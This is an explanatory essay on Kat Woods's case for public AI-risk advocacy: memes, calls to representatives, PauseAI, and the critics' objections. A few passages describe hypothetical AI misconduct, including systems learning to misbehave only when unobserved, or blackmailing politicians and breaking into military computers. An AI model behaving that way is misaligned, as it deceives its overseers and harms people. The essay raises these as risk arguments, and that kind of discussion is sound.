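# Kat Woods's case for taking AI risk to the general public

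## Background: Kat Woods and a field that avoided the public

Kat Woods is a charity founder who runs Nonlinear, an organisation that funds and starts projects to make artificial intelligence safer. She argues that people who fear a catastrophe from AI should say so to the general public, using ordinary, emotional language, jokes and memes. This went against the habits of the AI safety community (the researchers, charities, funders and forum writers who work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI). For years they spoke mainly to experts, officials and possible recruits, and many of them thought mass outreach to the public was reckless.

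### From vaccination reminders to AI

Woods came to AI from global health. She co-founded Charity Science Health, which texted families in India a week before a baby's vaccination was due and again the day before. The foundation Good Ventures gave $200,000 towards the first year. In *Charity Science* (2016), the charity evaluator GiveWell's account of that grant, GiveWell staff estimated the cost of saving a life at $5,000 to $10,000, compared with the charity's own estimate of about $2,000. They gave the charity a 15 percent chance of becoming or creating one of GiveWell's top charities by late 2019.

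GiveWell ended its support for Charity Science Health in May 2019. GiveWell (2019) explained that the programme looked about seven times as cost-effective as handing out cash, but the model behind that figure was underdeveloped and a proper trial would have been expensive. According to Woods's biography for Clearer Thinking's *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast, the charity helped vaccinate more than 200,000 children and was about as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation by GiveWell's estimates at the time. The comparison fits GiveWell's numbers, but GiveWell didn't trust the underlying model much, and when it withdrew, the charity had not yet run the randomised trial that could have settled the matter. Charity Science Health later merged with Suvita, another group working on vaccination in India, according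 to GiveWell's *Suvita* (2023).

By 2019 its founders had moved on to Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator whose staff first research what would help people or animals most per dollar, then recruit founders to build it. The programme has helped launch 50 nonprofits since 2018, according to Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026).

Nonlinear, launched in March 2021, was supposed to do something similar for AI. In *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund*, Woods and colleagues described the method: collect ideas in a spreadsheet, score them, try hard to find reasons to reject each one, and pay someone to carry out the ideas that remained. Emerson Spartz, who started Nonlinear with Woods, had built a career on making things go viral online. By December 2023 the organisation had received nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000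 from the Future Fund, according to *Nonlinear*, an entry on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Woods also runs the Nonlinear Network, where AI safety projects apply for money and donors can browse the applications. On Greenberg's podcast in July 2024, though, Woods named the campaign group PauseAI as the first recommendation for donors and said that listeners with time to spare should volunteer there.

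### What the community fears, and what a pause would be

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Woods worries more about extinction, reasoning that few things besides death are really permanent. AI could pose such a risk before it surpasses humans at everything. On Clearer Thinking, Woods used the term "minimum viable x-risk" for any configuration of AI capable of killing everyone, and gave the example of a dictator with a billion copies of a system no smarter than Einstein.

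The community mostly fears that an AI would do such a thing out of indifference, much as humans drive other species extinct because they want the land, not because they hate them. Developers train their systems to be helpful, but good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a system will pursue afterwards. Woods compares this to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce, yet humans invented birth control. Worse, training that removes visible misbehaviour could teach a system to misbehave only when it won't get caught. People might also use a powerful system to do harm.

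These are largely arguments by analogy, and Greenberg challenged them on that point, objecting that an AI poisoning every water supply on Earth sounds like magic. Woods replied that an AI could take more ordinary steps, such as hiring people, blackmailing politicians, breaking into military computers or provoking a nuclear war. Woods also conceded that no single scenario was very likely, since nobody can predict the moves of a much stronger player.

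A pause is a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, until developers can show that the new systems are safe. PauseAI (2024) asked for a stop to training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The term comes from a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause. PauseAI wanted a longer one from the beginning, and Holly Elmore, who leads its American branch, has explained that the group asks for an indefinite pause, until it is safe to resume.

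The demand is for a delay with no end date. Woods compared it to the rule for medicines, which makers have to prove safe before selling, and was happy for companies to go on building products with the models they already had. Specialists could work out the details, such as whether to cap the computing power that goes into a new model or require chips that someone can switch off remotely if a company breaks the rules. PauseAI thinks individual countries should start now, but accepts that none will hold back for long unless its rivals do too.

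Government limits on computing power also carry a risk. If researchers keep finding better ways to use the computing power they have, the first large training run after a pause could advance much further than anyone expected, possibly reaching capabilities the pause was meant to prevent. Campaigners acknowledged this in 2023 and suggested raising the limit in small scheduled steps, though they still expected a pause to improve safety on balance.

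### The inside game

Before 2023, few people in AI safety were asking for any of this in public. People in the field instead sought change through private contact with companies, officials and experts, an approach they call the inside game. They took research jobs at the AI companies, advised governments and wrote for think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 history of the strategy, lists what the strategy appears to have achieved. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that made AI companies disclose more. Britain's AI Security Institute hired talent from the leading companies to test their models, and other countries copied it. The European Union's AI Act included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had championed. Inside the companies, researchers secured computing power for safety work.

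It is hard to say how much of that the insiders caused, and some of it did not last. The Trump administration rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Critics also complained that companies could point to their safety staff while racing ahead as before.

The field preferred private work partly because AI risk was awkward to discuss. Talk of machines that might end humanity sounded like science fiction, even to people who built AI. In the discussion around *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, a former researcher at a big technology company's AI lab recalled that raising the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas, was a faux pas even over lunch, because it distracted people from their work and implied that the work was harmful. People who got that reaction from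 colleagues had little reason to expect a better one from strangers.

The field has since become less reluctant to address the public. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from 2025, called hedged messaging in Washington useless at best. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 safety groups were courting YouTube and TikTok creators. But *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, also from 2026, still found almost no major safety organisation doing activism or building coalitions.

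### Why outreach looked dangerous

Woods encountered the field's older attitude in 2021, on or soon after the day Nonlinear was announced. Under *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund*, a commenter warned that a project which seemed naive, slapdash or weird could damage the reputations of everyone else working on AI risk. The commenter also raised the unilateralist's curse: if twenty well-meaning people can each launch a risky project alone, the one who most overrates it decides for everybody. Woods, who would later advocate using memes, agreed and promised to be "extremely cautious in launching things". She said she had dropped a project the year before because some experts disliked it, even though their reasons had not been convincing.

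The fuller case against mass outreach developed on the community's forums, mostly around 2023, just after ChatGPT had made the subject widely interesting. Much of it concerned what gets lost when a message is shortened. To worry about AI in the way the community does, a person has to accept that AI could become enormously powerful fairly soon and that building it in a hurry is dangerous. The first idea is easier to grasp, and a listener who takes in only that may decide that the right country should build it first, and go to help it do so. This had reportedly happened more than once already, and national security officials, whose job is to think about rival countries, seemed especially prone to it.

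A bare warning that "AI is dangerous" also leaves people unable to tell a real solution from a fake one, because they don't know why AI might be dangerous. If companies train away the embarrassing incidents, the public may relax even though the systems have only learned to look good under inspection. People who made this argument wanted to explain enough that a listener could hold a reasonable position through a long, detailed argument. They still wanted readers to talk to their friends and video makers to address their regular audiences. They had more doubts about reaching strangers through viral memes, though they said they would be delighted if somebody managed it.

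Another fear was that a mistake in a viral video would be hard to correct. Online persuasion is mostly broadcast, and the first account people hear of a subject tends to fix how they think about it. People copy many of their opinions from the first slick video they see. Even writers who wanted mass outreach therefore thought that the case had to be right the first time, and that a speaker should make clear which details could turn out wrong without changing the conclusion.

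Another concern was that public campaigns would be dishonest. One sceptic argued that most of the public would never follow the real argument, so a successful campaign would work by spreading false beliefs that happened to favour slowing down AI. Forum writers call persuasion that bypasses a listener's reason the "Dark Arts", and appealing to fear is an obvious example.

More than a year later, somebody tried to answer this with an argument that people could follow without understanding machine learning. A campaigner could truthfully say that companies are trying to build something smarter than humans, that leading experts disagree about whether this will end in disaster, and that an unnecessary delay is a much smaller mistake than extinction. The argument was meant for people who skip elections because they feel too ignorant to choose, and the proposal included a survey to find out whether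 they really think this way.

This is a pretty good reply to the charge of manipulation because it appeals to the caution people already use in daily life, without hiding the uncertainty. It is weaker as an argument for a pause. The same reasoning would stop any technology that some experts called deadly, so listeners still have to judge whether to take these experts seriously, even though the argument was meant to make that unnecessary.

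The last worry was about what supporters would do once won over. People who joined over stolen artwork or biased software might demand laws that did nothing about extinction. Some left-leaning audiences online already regarded talk of extinction as industry hype. Governments might hear the warning and decide that they should own something so powerful. Others in the community thought the publicity of early 2023 had come too soon, and that alarm so far ahead of the danger could itself do harm.

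### The first calls to go public

Some people already thought the public could understand AI risk. One academic had been reporting since about 2017 that Uber drivers, strangers at parties and professors in other fields easily understood that things smarter than us could outsmart us. In the spring of 2023 others made the same point more urgently. They found that friends outside technology agreed at once and sometimes finished the argument for them. Years of fighting with AI enthusiasts on Twitter had given the community a false idea of its audience.

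They also answered the tactical objections. They argued that a campaign takes months to prepare, so waiting for the perfect moment means missing it. Politeness to the AI companies had produced few visible results. Governments would notice AI's power anyway, so they should hear about the risks at the same time. A movement was already forming, whether or not the people who knew the subject best joined it. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, also from 2023, was more measured. It argued that alarming behaviour by chatbots such as Microsoft's Bing would frighten people anyway, and that the community should be ready to use those moments well, without fear-mongering.

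Polls were better evidence than conversations with friends, who are inclined to agree. Elmore drew inspiration from the polls that followed the six-month letter. YouGov found that 58 to 61 percent of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording, and Rethink Priorities, a research group, repeated the question and got 51 percent. That is a lot of support for an idea that most respondents had probably just heard of. It doesn't show that they would base their votes on it, or that people in other countries agreed, since international surveys found Americans among the more pessimistic about AI.

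The campaigners drew their larger argument from animal welfare, where some activists negotiate with food companies and others protest outside them, and the protests help the negotiators get better results. Public pressure would similarly make it politically safer for officials to regulate AI and give AI companies a reason to let outsiders test their models, which would help people working with those officials and companies directly. "Pause" suited such a campaign because it is short and hard to misread, whereas a legislature can interpret a demand to "align" or "regulate" AI to mean almost anything.

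Campaigners cited the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the American prohibition of alcohol as evidence that advocacy works, while admitting that cause and effect are difficult to establish in such cases. Prohibition is an awkward example because it shows that a movement with good slogans can change a constitution, but the country repealed it after thirteen years. Sceptics had feared that a popular campaign about AI would also push for the wrong law.

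Some readers who liked the idea of a public campaign worried about its tone. They preferred the example of Martin Luther King to that of PETA, the animal rights group known for its stunts, and feared that hostility would reward whoever produced the most outrage. Supporters of a pause replied that friendly methods had hardly been tried and should come first, but that nonviolent confrontation should remain an option. They argued that people can loathe PETA and still gradually move towards its opinions.

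## Woods's argument, 2022 to 2025

The campaigners of 2023 argued that ordinary people could understand AI risk. Woods thought that most people already wanted AI development slowed or regulated and only had to say so. She came closest to stating this view in full in a July 2024 interview on Clearer Thinking, especially in the last part, where Greenberg asked what a single person could do. She argued, roughly, that politicians and companies don't realise what most people want, so it helps to say it publicly, which takes only minutes. The difficulty, in her account, is that the danger is too abstract to move people the way other causes do.

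### What people already want

In the interview, Woods said support for moving cautiously was "well above 50%", but that she couldn't remember the exact figures. She thought the people who weren't worried were a small minority inside technology circles, while the average person asked why anyone was building this at all. She saw worry about jobs as an early stage of the same concern: "First they take your jobs, and then they'll kill you all."

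The 2023 polls, which found majorities in favor of a pause, roughly support her. They also surprised the AI safety community. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore recalled people in the field saying that the public didn't understand AI risk, and that a politician who heard about it would think you were crazy.

By 2026 there was also plenty of hostility to AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll from that year on negative views of AI, and argues that the frustration behind angry memes and Instagram comments is more widespread than the AI safety community seems to realise. But disliking AI is different from wanting to stop its development, and both are different from fearing extinction. The tech journalist Brian Merchant, whom Transformer quotes, traced some of the anger to a belief that billionaire AI executives answer to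 almost nobody. Protests about future superintelligence drew on a smaller group of people. The 2026 evidence therefore supports Woods's claim that unease is common more strongly than her claim that most people want what she wants.

Agreement is also distinct from salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote or act. According to *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Americans of both parties agree that AI threatens human existence once somebody draws their attention to it, but mostly nobody does. Many people know AI only as a free chatbot, and assume that programmers wrote all of it by hand and can control it. Woods had noticed the same misunderstanding, and told Greenberg that even the developers had almost no idea what was happening inside their systems.

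A pollster gets people to think about AI for about a minute. Most of them can say yes to a pause when asked and never mention it to their representative. Woods could reply that this is why people need to make noise, but the noise would then have to make people care more as well as reveal what they already think.

### The emperor's new clothes

Woods compared the situation to the story of the emperor with no clothes, in which everybody knows he is naked but goes along with it. She therefore saw value in being the person who says loudly on social media that they care about AI and that other people do too. She thought liking and sharing other people's posts also helped, so she defended "slacktivism", the usual insult for activism done by clicking on things. Her suggestions included adding the pause emoji to a profile name, and the title of *All of Kat Woods 🔶 ⏸️'s Comments + Replies* on the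 EA Forum shows that she has done so herself.

In the familiar version of "The Emperor's New Clothes", the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked, but when the child says so, each person learns that the others see it too. The result is common knowledge, which means that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that this is known. Woods didn't use the term in the interview, but some allies do. Doom Debates' *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk* says that Liron Shapira's debate show aims to build "society-wide common knowledge" that experts, leaders and famous people are treating superintelligence as an urgent risk. The show relies on prominent guests to do this, while Woods's approach relies on large numbers of ordinary people.

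A made-up example shows how much one person speaking up can matter. It is based on threshold models, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter used in the 1970s to explain why crowds of similar people can behave very differently. Suppose ten colleagues all privately want AI slowed, but each will say so only after hearing a certain number of others say it.

| Voices each of the ten needs to hear first | How many speak | How many speak if an outsider speaks too |
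|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the boldest colleague speaks, which is enough for the next one to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken. The middle row is the same except that one person needs to hear two voices instead of one, so only the boldest colleague speaks. If an outsider joins in, the two people waiting for two voices also speak, which makes four, and soon everybody has spoken. In the bottom row, one outsider has no effect, and it would take four to get the other nine colleagues talking. A private poll would find unanimous support in all three groups.

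The economist Timur Kuran applied similar reasoning to political revolutions, including those of 1989 in Eastern Europe. People who hide their preferences from the authorities also hide them from each other, so nobody can tell how close a society is to changing, and the change surprises even those who take part. This is encouraging for Woods, because one more post may be enough to get a quiet public to speak up, although nobody can know beforehand whether it will have any effect.

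The people Kuran described kept quiet because honesty was dangerous. A milder version of this applies to a machine learning researcher who learned not to bring up safety at lunch, or an official afraid of sounding like a crank. It fits the general public less well. Most people risk nothing by telling a neighbour that AI worries them, and if they don't mention it, they are probably thinking about something else. A post can still remind them of the worry, as an advertisement would.

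Some campaigners for a pause use a different kind of threshold, which is the amount of evidence a person needs before becoming concerned about superhuman AI. They picture these thresholds as a bell curve across the public, and expect more and more people to pass theirs as AI improves. If they are right, people will become concerned mostly because of advances in AI, and campaigners should spend their time organising those who are already worried.

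### Three minutes on the phone

Woods also told listeners to write to and call their representatives, and said she had heard that a call could take as little as three minutes. People who worked in politics had told her that constituents seldom write and hardly ever call, so those who do get attention. She joked that our forefathers had to risk their lives in battle and we only have to make a phone call. When Greenberg pointed out how scared people are of phone calls, Woods replied that the two took the same amount of fear and bravery.

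An action that takes three minutes doesn't have to accomplish much to be worth doing. But it is also less informative because it takes so little effort. A politician who sees a thousand likes learns that a thousand people, possibly abroad, clicked a button. The politician learns a bit more from a call from the district, since hardly anyone bothers to call, and it is better evidence that the caller might vote on the issue. Of the actions Woods recommended, calling probably does the most to show how much the issue matters to voters.

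Woods also thought the companies and governments were closer to agreement than they looked. The heads of AI companies say they can't slow down because China might get there first, and in her account the Chinese government says much the same about its rivals. She wanted to get everybody into a room where each could say "I'll stop if you stop". Greenberg doubted that they wanted to stop at all, rather than to keep anyone else from getting ahead. Woods agreed that some might just be saying the right thing, but proposed pushing them to follow through anyway.

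Her account of how a pause would spread between countries resembles the threshold example. After Britain abolished slavery on its own soil, she said, it pressed others to do the same, partly out of moral concern and partly because it didn't want competitors to keep an advantage it had given up. A country that paused AI would have the same motives, and each new member would add to the pressure on the rest. The weak point is that somebody has to go first, and the heads of the companies were telling the public that they couldn't.

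Woods's case depends on the idea that public pressure can slow a technology down, which Greenberg said many people would find ridiculous. Woods answered that regulation slows technology all the time, which she usually hates. Societies decided against human cloning, and most countries that want nuclear weapons still don't have them. She expected AI to be easier to stop than nuclear weapons in one respect, because North Korea could copy a bomb that others had already invented, but if the leading AI developers stop, nobody has a dangerous system to copy. Cloning is the less convincing precedent because it never had an industry nearly as large as AI's behind it.

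### Nothing to take a picture of

In her earlier charity work, Woods could show people a photograph of a hungry child, which would trigger their protective instincts. With AI she had a list of possibilities, such as nuclear war, "gray goo" (tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume everything) or everyone suddenly dying for no apparent reason. She thought the lack of a concrete image was part of why people weren't taking the risk seriously enough. Greenberg agreed that there was nothing to visualise except a blank window of text.

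This could also explain why people tell a pollster they are worried and then do nothing, which fits the gap between agreement and salience. It is less clear what should replace the photograph. A picture of a hungry child shows who is in trouble and suggests what they need, but an equally vivid picture of an AI disaster would not suggest a remedy, least of all one as specific as a cap on computing power. Woods's usual solution was to compare AI with something people already knew.

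### The boy who cried "5 percent"

Before she argued for a pause, Woods retold the fable of the boy who cried wolf with an honest boy in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022), which first appeared on Twitter and her blog. Three times the boy shouts that there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf. The first time, the villagers come running, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The second time, only some of them come. The third time, nobody does, and the wolf eats them all. Woods drew the moral that a serious but improbable danger can be expected to produce many false alarms before it arrives. Her main example was pandemics. SARS and H1N1 had frightened people without becoming the catastrophe they feared, and then COVID-19 came.

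Each quiet night is only weak evidence against the boy. Suppose the villagers think it equally likely that he is right about the 5 percent and that there are no wolves at all. The chance that he is right falls from 50 percent to about 47 percent after two quiet nights, and to about 26 percent after twenty. If running outside will save the village from any wolf that is there, a 5 percent chance of a wolf makes going worthwhile whenever an attack would be more than twenty times as bad as the trip. *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* similarly argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth it.

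These calculations treat each night as a separate 5 percent chance. One reader, Michael Plant, asked whether that was what the boy meant. Another pointed out that the boy's figure originally rose with each alarm, which might teach people to start worrying only at, say, 15 percent. Woods admitted that she hadn't given this much thought and agreed to keep the figure at 5 percent every time.

The story is memorable and makes a real point about probability to people who would never read a paper on it, but it leaves out where the 5 percent comes from. As another reader objected, the villagers have no reason to think this boy judges wolves better than they do, and he would have done better to explain his estimate, say why 5 percent was enough to act on, and tell them how to check. Those are the things people argue about with AI. A false alarm also does little harm in the story, since the villagers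 only have to get out of bed. Halting an industry is far more disruptive, and nobody could check the next morning whether the danger had been real.

The villagers are surprising given what Woods said later. In 2022 she saw the public as the problem, because it couldn't think in probabilities and the media would remove any nuance. By 2024 she thought the average person had sound instincts and the technologists couldn't see the danger. The two views are compatible if people are good at sensing a threat but bad at remembering percentages. That would be a reason to stop leading with numbers, and in the 2024 interview she mostly stopped, telling listeners only that the probability was "high enough".

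### People as the chickens

In the interview, she relied most on comparing humans facing a superintelligence to animals facing humans. She said that humans are already the superintelligent species on Earth, and that this has gone badly for nearly all other animals. She added that even dogs, which people love, are taken from their families as puppies and left alone for half the day.

Woods then argued that an AI that wanted something from people could be worse than one that merely wanted their land. She compared elephants with pigs. Humans destroy elephants' homes, but pigs are worse off because humans want something from them that requires keeping them alive. Woods imagined a Meta system whose only goal was clicks on Facebook ads, keeping people in something like a factory farm where they clicked forever. She advised treating animals the way you would want a superintelligence to treat you.

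The chicken analogy makes the risk much less abstract. Listeners can picture a chicken that can't understand what is happening or stop it. They also understand, without a technical explanation, that the farmer doesn't have to hate the chicken.

Chickens didn't build humans, but developers choose what to train an AI on and can test it before release. The argument about AI risk is largely about whether that will be enough. Woods acknowledged that it would be "awesome" if the training worked, and gave separate reasons for doubting it. The chicken comparison doesn't include those reasons, so someone who remembers only the comparison will miss them.

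Greenberg noticed another gap, that cruelty to animals might be peculiar to humans. He suggested a more general argument, that anything pushing very hard towards one goal tends to sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. Woods agreed and added that people would like only a few of the almost endless possible goals. The general argument is better than the one about chickens, but much harder to put in a meme.

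### Memes, jokes and caution

Woods is best known in the community for memes, but she has said little in public about why she posts them. Her LessWrong account, KatWoods, lists twenty posts between August 2022 and September 2025, on subjects from impostor syndrome to alcohol, and none has a title about memes or mass outreach. She wrote on the EA Forum that she was having "pretty good success" with online outreach and thought others could replicate it. She didn't want to share her strategies publicly but offered to swap tips in private, which makes her success hard for others to check.

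She did discuss one word choice, calling AI companies "labs", which some people dislike because it sounds respectable. Woods thought the word could help because it also suggests mad scientists and something escaping, though she said the effect depended on the audience. David Moss, another forum user, expected "labs" to make people think better of the companies and pointed out that somebody could test this.

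Woods has been more direct about the community's caution, writing that people in AI safety and effective altruism who care about status are more likely to worry about downside risks because the community rewards that worry with respect and funding. She thought many of them were trying to avoid failures that would make them look bad when they should have been trying to do the most good. This contrasts sharply with her position in 2021, when she promised to be extremely cautious herself. Concern for status may well explain some of the caution, but a worry can be correct even if people have selfish reasons for it.

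Woods's practice is easier to document than the reasoning behind it. A critic writing as "just browsing" described Woods as a power user who posted memes across several subreddits, and disliked the packaging but said the facts behind the memes were usually right. Allies argue in the introduction to the *ai safety memes wiki* that memes at their best make key points "sticky and easily sharable". Another supporter of shorter messages counted nine AI safety emails in a single week, averaging 2,699 words each.

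Woods probably posts memes for the reasons she gave Greenberg in defence of slacktivism. A meme takes seconds to read and share, and it makes an abstract danger concrete. Its upvote count also shows each reader how many others approve, which the crowd in "The Emperor's New Clothes" could not see. On a subreddit about AI, however, most of those others came because they were already interested in AI.

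In June 2025 Woods was a guest speaker at a training event in London for people interested in volunteering for PauseAI. The programme, PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), listed training in social media strategy and a panel on how to talk to the public about AI risks, but no topic for her talk. The weekend ended with a protest.

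## Objections in 2025: credibility and polarization

Around January 2025, the critic just_browsing posted "Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods" on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community argues. The critic, who also considered AI safety a pressing issue, complained about Woods's content, the "vibes" of the subreddits where she posted it, and her conduct. The complaint was partly about whether her memes were helping.

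### Explaining and persuading

The memes felt like engagement bait to just_browsing, who wanted to learn something but felt pushed towards a conclusion. "It feels like it is making me stupider," the user wrote. When a reader asked for an example, just_browsing chose a meme that seemed to imply that every objection to AI x-risk was easy to debunk and that only a stupid person could remain unconvinced. The meme gave no sign that thoughtful people had worked on these questions for years and still found them hard.

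Another user, seed, found the memes funny and thought just_browsing was applying LessWrong's rules to Reddit. Seed argued that LessWrong users try to explain rather than persuade because the site exists to make people more rational. Elsewhere, in seed's view, persuasion is an ordinary way to get something done, and AI safety needs to stop companies from deploying unsafe AI. Seed thought emotion was fine as long as it didn't push people into beliefs that contradict the facts, because feelings get people to act and people like to know that others share theirs. Many of the memes also answered bad arguments, which seed considered normal debate.

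This is a good answer to the complaint that the memes persuade, but a weaker one to the complaint about uncertainty. A meme can be right about each objection and still leave readers falsely believing that the matter is settled, which would be a fault by seed's own standard. Lack of space only partly excuses this, since Woods's fable about the 5 percent chance of a wolf was about uncertainty and first appeared on Twitter.

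just_browsing probably didn't object to emotion either. The post mentioned that its author had gone vegan because of Brian Tomasik's essays on animal suffering and videos of machines grinding up male chicks. Those videos are very emotional, but they show something that really happens. Woods had told Greenberg that there is nothing to photograph in AI risk, so a meme about it has to evoke emotion without real footage.

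### The comparison with PETA

The post compared Woods's memes to those of PETA, which just_browsing thought most people found cringeworthy. It argued that bad enough memes might stop people from taking AI safety seriously, much as PETA may have put some people off veganism. In the comments, just_browsing gave two more examples of bad publicity, a Pepsi commercial that caused a backlash and a Wendy's commercial that viewers mocked for its dated memes. Any attention may help a brand, but just_browsing doubted that the same was true of a cause.

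In reply, seed said that PETA is trying to protect animals, not to be popular, and that it seems to succeed. McDonald's agreed to basic welfare improvements for farmed animals after two years of negotiations and more than 400 demonstrations. More than a dozen companies, including Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson, gave up the forced swim test, in which laboratories drop small animals into water they can't climb out of. Ringling Bros. stopped using animals in its circus after 36 years of protests.

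PETA wrote this list itself and takes credit for the results. It got them through negotiations, demonstrations, undercover investigations and lawsuits rather than memes, so they are a better defence of PauseAI's protests than of Woods's Reddit posts. A company may give in to people it dislikes because refusing is more trouble than agreeing, but a pause needs the support of legislators, who have more reason to care what voters think of the people asking for it.

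just_browsing admitted to knowing little about PETA's overall effect. A quick search suggested that PETA had helped bring vegetarian food to fast-food chains but might also have made the public like vegetarians less. In an older post, the same user had asked how much extreme members hurt a movement, and guessed that they do less harm in veganism, where many people act independently, than in politics, where a few elections decide the outcome. Passing a national law to pause AI seems more like winning an election, so on that reasoning bad publicity would hurt AI safety more than it hurts veganism.

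### What upvotes measure

Woods's memes got high scores on Reddit, which may be evidence that people wanted them. The scores could also come from a selection effect that just_browsing pointed out, in which people who dislike the memes leave and those who enjoy them stay.

If half of a subreddit's 1,000 readers upvote a certain kind of meme and half downvote it, the meme's score is zero. If 400 of the downvoters then get fed up and leave, the next such meme scores 400, although nobody has changed their mind. It would also score 400 if nobody had left and 200 downvoters had switched to upvoting. The two cases differ in how many readers remain, which the score doesn't show.

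The same problem affects just_browsing's claim that the subreddits had been more varied six months earlier and that power users such as Woods were making them alike. This was an impression, since Reddit offered no obvious way to see a subreddit's past front pages, as just_browsing conceded. seed objected that someone who wanted to know could have run a survey or asked Woods privately, and called publishing the post instead "concern trolling", meaning hostile criticism that poses as worry. Another reader considered the post a personal attack because it named Woods in the headline and criticized her, on a forum where she had a reputation to lose, for things she had done on a different site.

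In reply, just_browsing said the post was partly venting for fun, and that the fun had "landed with absolutely nobody", but that the question of whether the memes did more good than harm was sincere. Neither side had the data to answer it, and seed agreed that somebody should measure which methods work and accepted that the memes might be out of place on some of the subreddits.

Woods did not reply with a LessWrong post of her own. The KatWoods account published nothing there between 20 December 2024 and 30 June 2025, and the 30 June post was advice for would-be vegans about mussels and oysters.

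### The first time people hear of it

In February 2025 Thane Ruthenis agreed with Woods about whom to address but disliked much of the advocacy reaching that audience. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* distinguishes persuasion, which changes what people believe, from framing, which changes how much weight they give to beliefs they already hold. Drawing on a paper about public opinion, Ruthenis argued that persuasion works badly on people who know a subject well and works best on the first attempt, because a failed attempt leaves the listener knowing more about the subject and therefore harder to persuade.

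Machine learning researchers, American officials and heavy Twitter users had already heard the case for AI risk, and Ruthenis thought nearly all of them had made up their minds. One commenter countered that, in their experience, researchers were updating their views all the time. The general public had barely heard the case, so it was the best audience left, but also the one with whom a clumsy first attempt would do the most damage.

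Ruthenis's post, which does not mention Woods, used the X account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes as an example of what not to do. The account spoke mainly to Twitter users and kept calling AI models "shoggoths", after the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, without explaining the word. Ruthenis thought its tone was better suited to gathering frightened fanatics than to reaching anyone new. Ruthenis preferred comedians, newspapers and podcasts with a broad audience. The post also suggested asking who would control a superintelligence, if anyone could, since hardly anybody trusts governments, companies or billionaires with that much power.

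The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that has been informing the public about these risks since 2021, defended the AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes account. The founder considered online communication, including that account, "firmly net positive" because some posts and interviews about x-risk get millions of views, too many to come only from a bubble, and because journalists use X too. But the founder also reported in the same comment that the Observatory's research found the best results when a leading AI professor spoke in a media outlet people trust, and that longer items had more effect. Memes are short and usually don't feature a professor, though they might lead some people to watch such an interview.

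Ruthenis similarly worried that passers-by at a PauseAI protest learn that some people are against something, but not why, and that the first thing many people learned about x-risk might be that "crazy fringe protestors" believed in it. A PauseAI organiser answered that big protests start as small ones, and that there was no evidence for the feared backlash. The San Francisco protests had been drawing a fairly constant 25 to 40 people. Another commenter had seen large protests in Germany, over internet freedom and a railway station, start without months of small ones. Others thought the German protests had drawn on decades of environmental campaigning, and that an organisation that looks useless now could therefore matter a great deal after a frightening incident.

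When Ruthenis asked whether PauseAI had checked how bystanders react, the organiser said that there is no clean historical dataset on such questions. A volunteer proposed handing out flyers on a busy street and writing down what happened. The volunteer expected a quarter to a half of people to be open to the idea of existential risk, and most of the rest to pay more attention to unemployment, deepfakes or military AI.

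### Leicht's case against building a movement

Woods could answer most of the complaints about memes by making them funnier, with less jargon and more honesty about what nobody knows. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, raised an objection that would apply even to a mass movement without memes. In September 2025, shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, he argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that funders and policy organisations should keep well away from efforts to build such a movement.

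The argument starts from the premise that complicated warnings about losing control of AI have not caught on as a political platform, despite plenty of publicity. To recruit people, a movement would therefore have to draw on feelings they already have about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies, with a message simple enough to suit all these concerns.

People who join a movement commit themselves to a few demands and judge its success by them, so changing the demands later can feel like betrayal. But AI policy needs to change often because companies keep changing how they build AI. Leicht cited a cap of 10^25 calculations on training and a pause at the level of GPT-4 as demands that had already become unworkable. PauseAI had asked for something very close to the GPT-4 pause only a year earlier.

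Other campaigns avoid this problem by measuring their progress. Road safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everybody can see whether road deaths are falling. There is no comparable measure of extinction risk, and an apparent victory may even increase it, for instance if companies stop releasing their most advanced models but keep using them internally. Leicht expected that, without such a measure, the movement would cling to old demands or drift towards whatever angered its members most. Politicians could then satisfy it with rules that sounded tough on AI but did little for safety.

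One commenter doubted the claim about fixed demands, using Leicht's own example of Brexit. Leicht thought the Brexit campaign had succeeded because it had a single goal, and that its supporters would not easily move on to another. The commenter pointed out that much the same coalition had since reassembled under the same leader, claiming that elites had thwarted Brexit. A populist movement for a pause could likewise keep finding new demands and new elites to blame. The commenter admitted that this would make the movement more durable but would not improve its policies.

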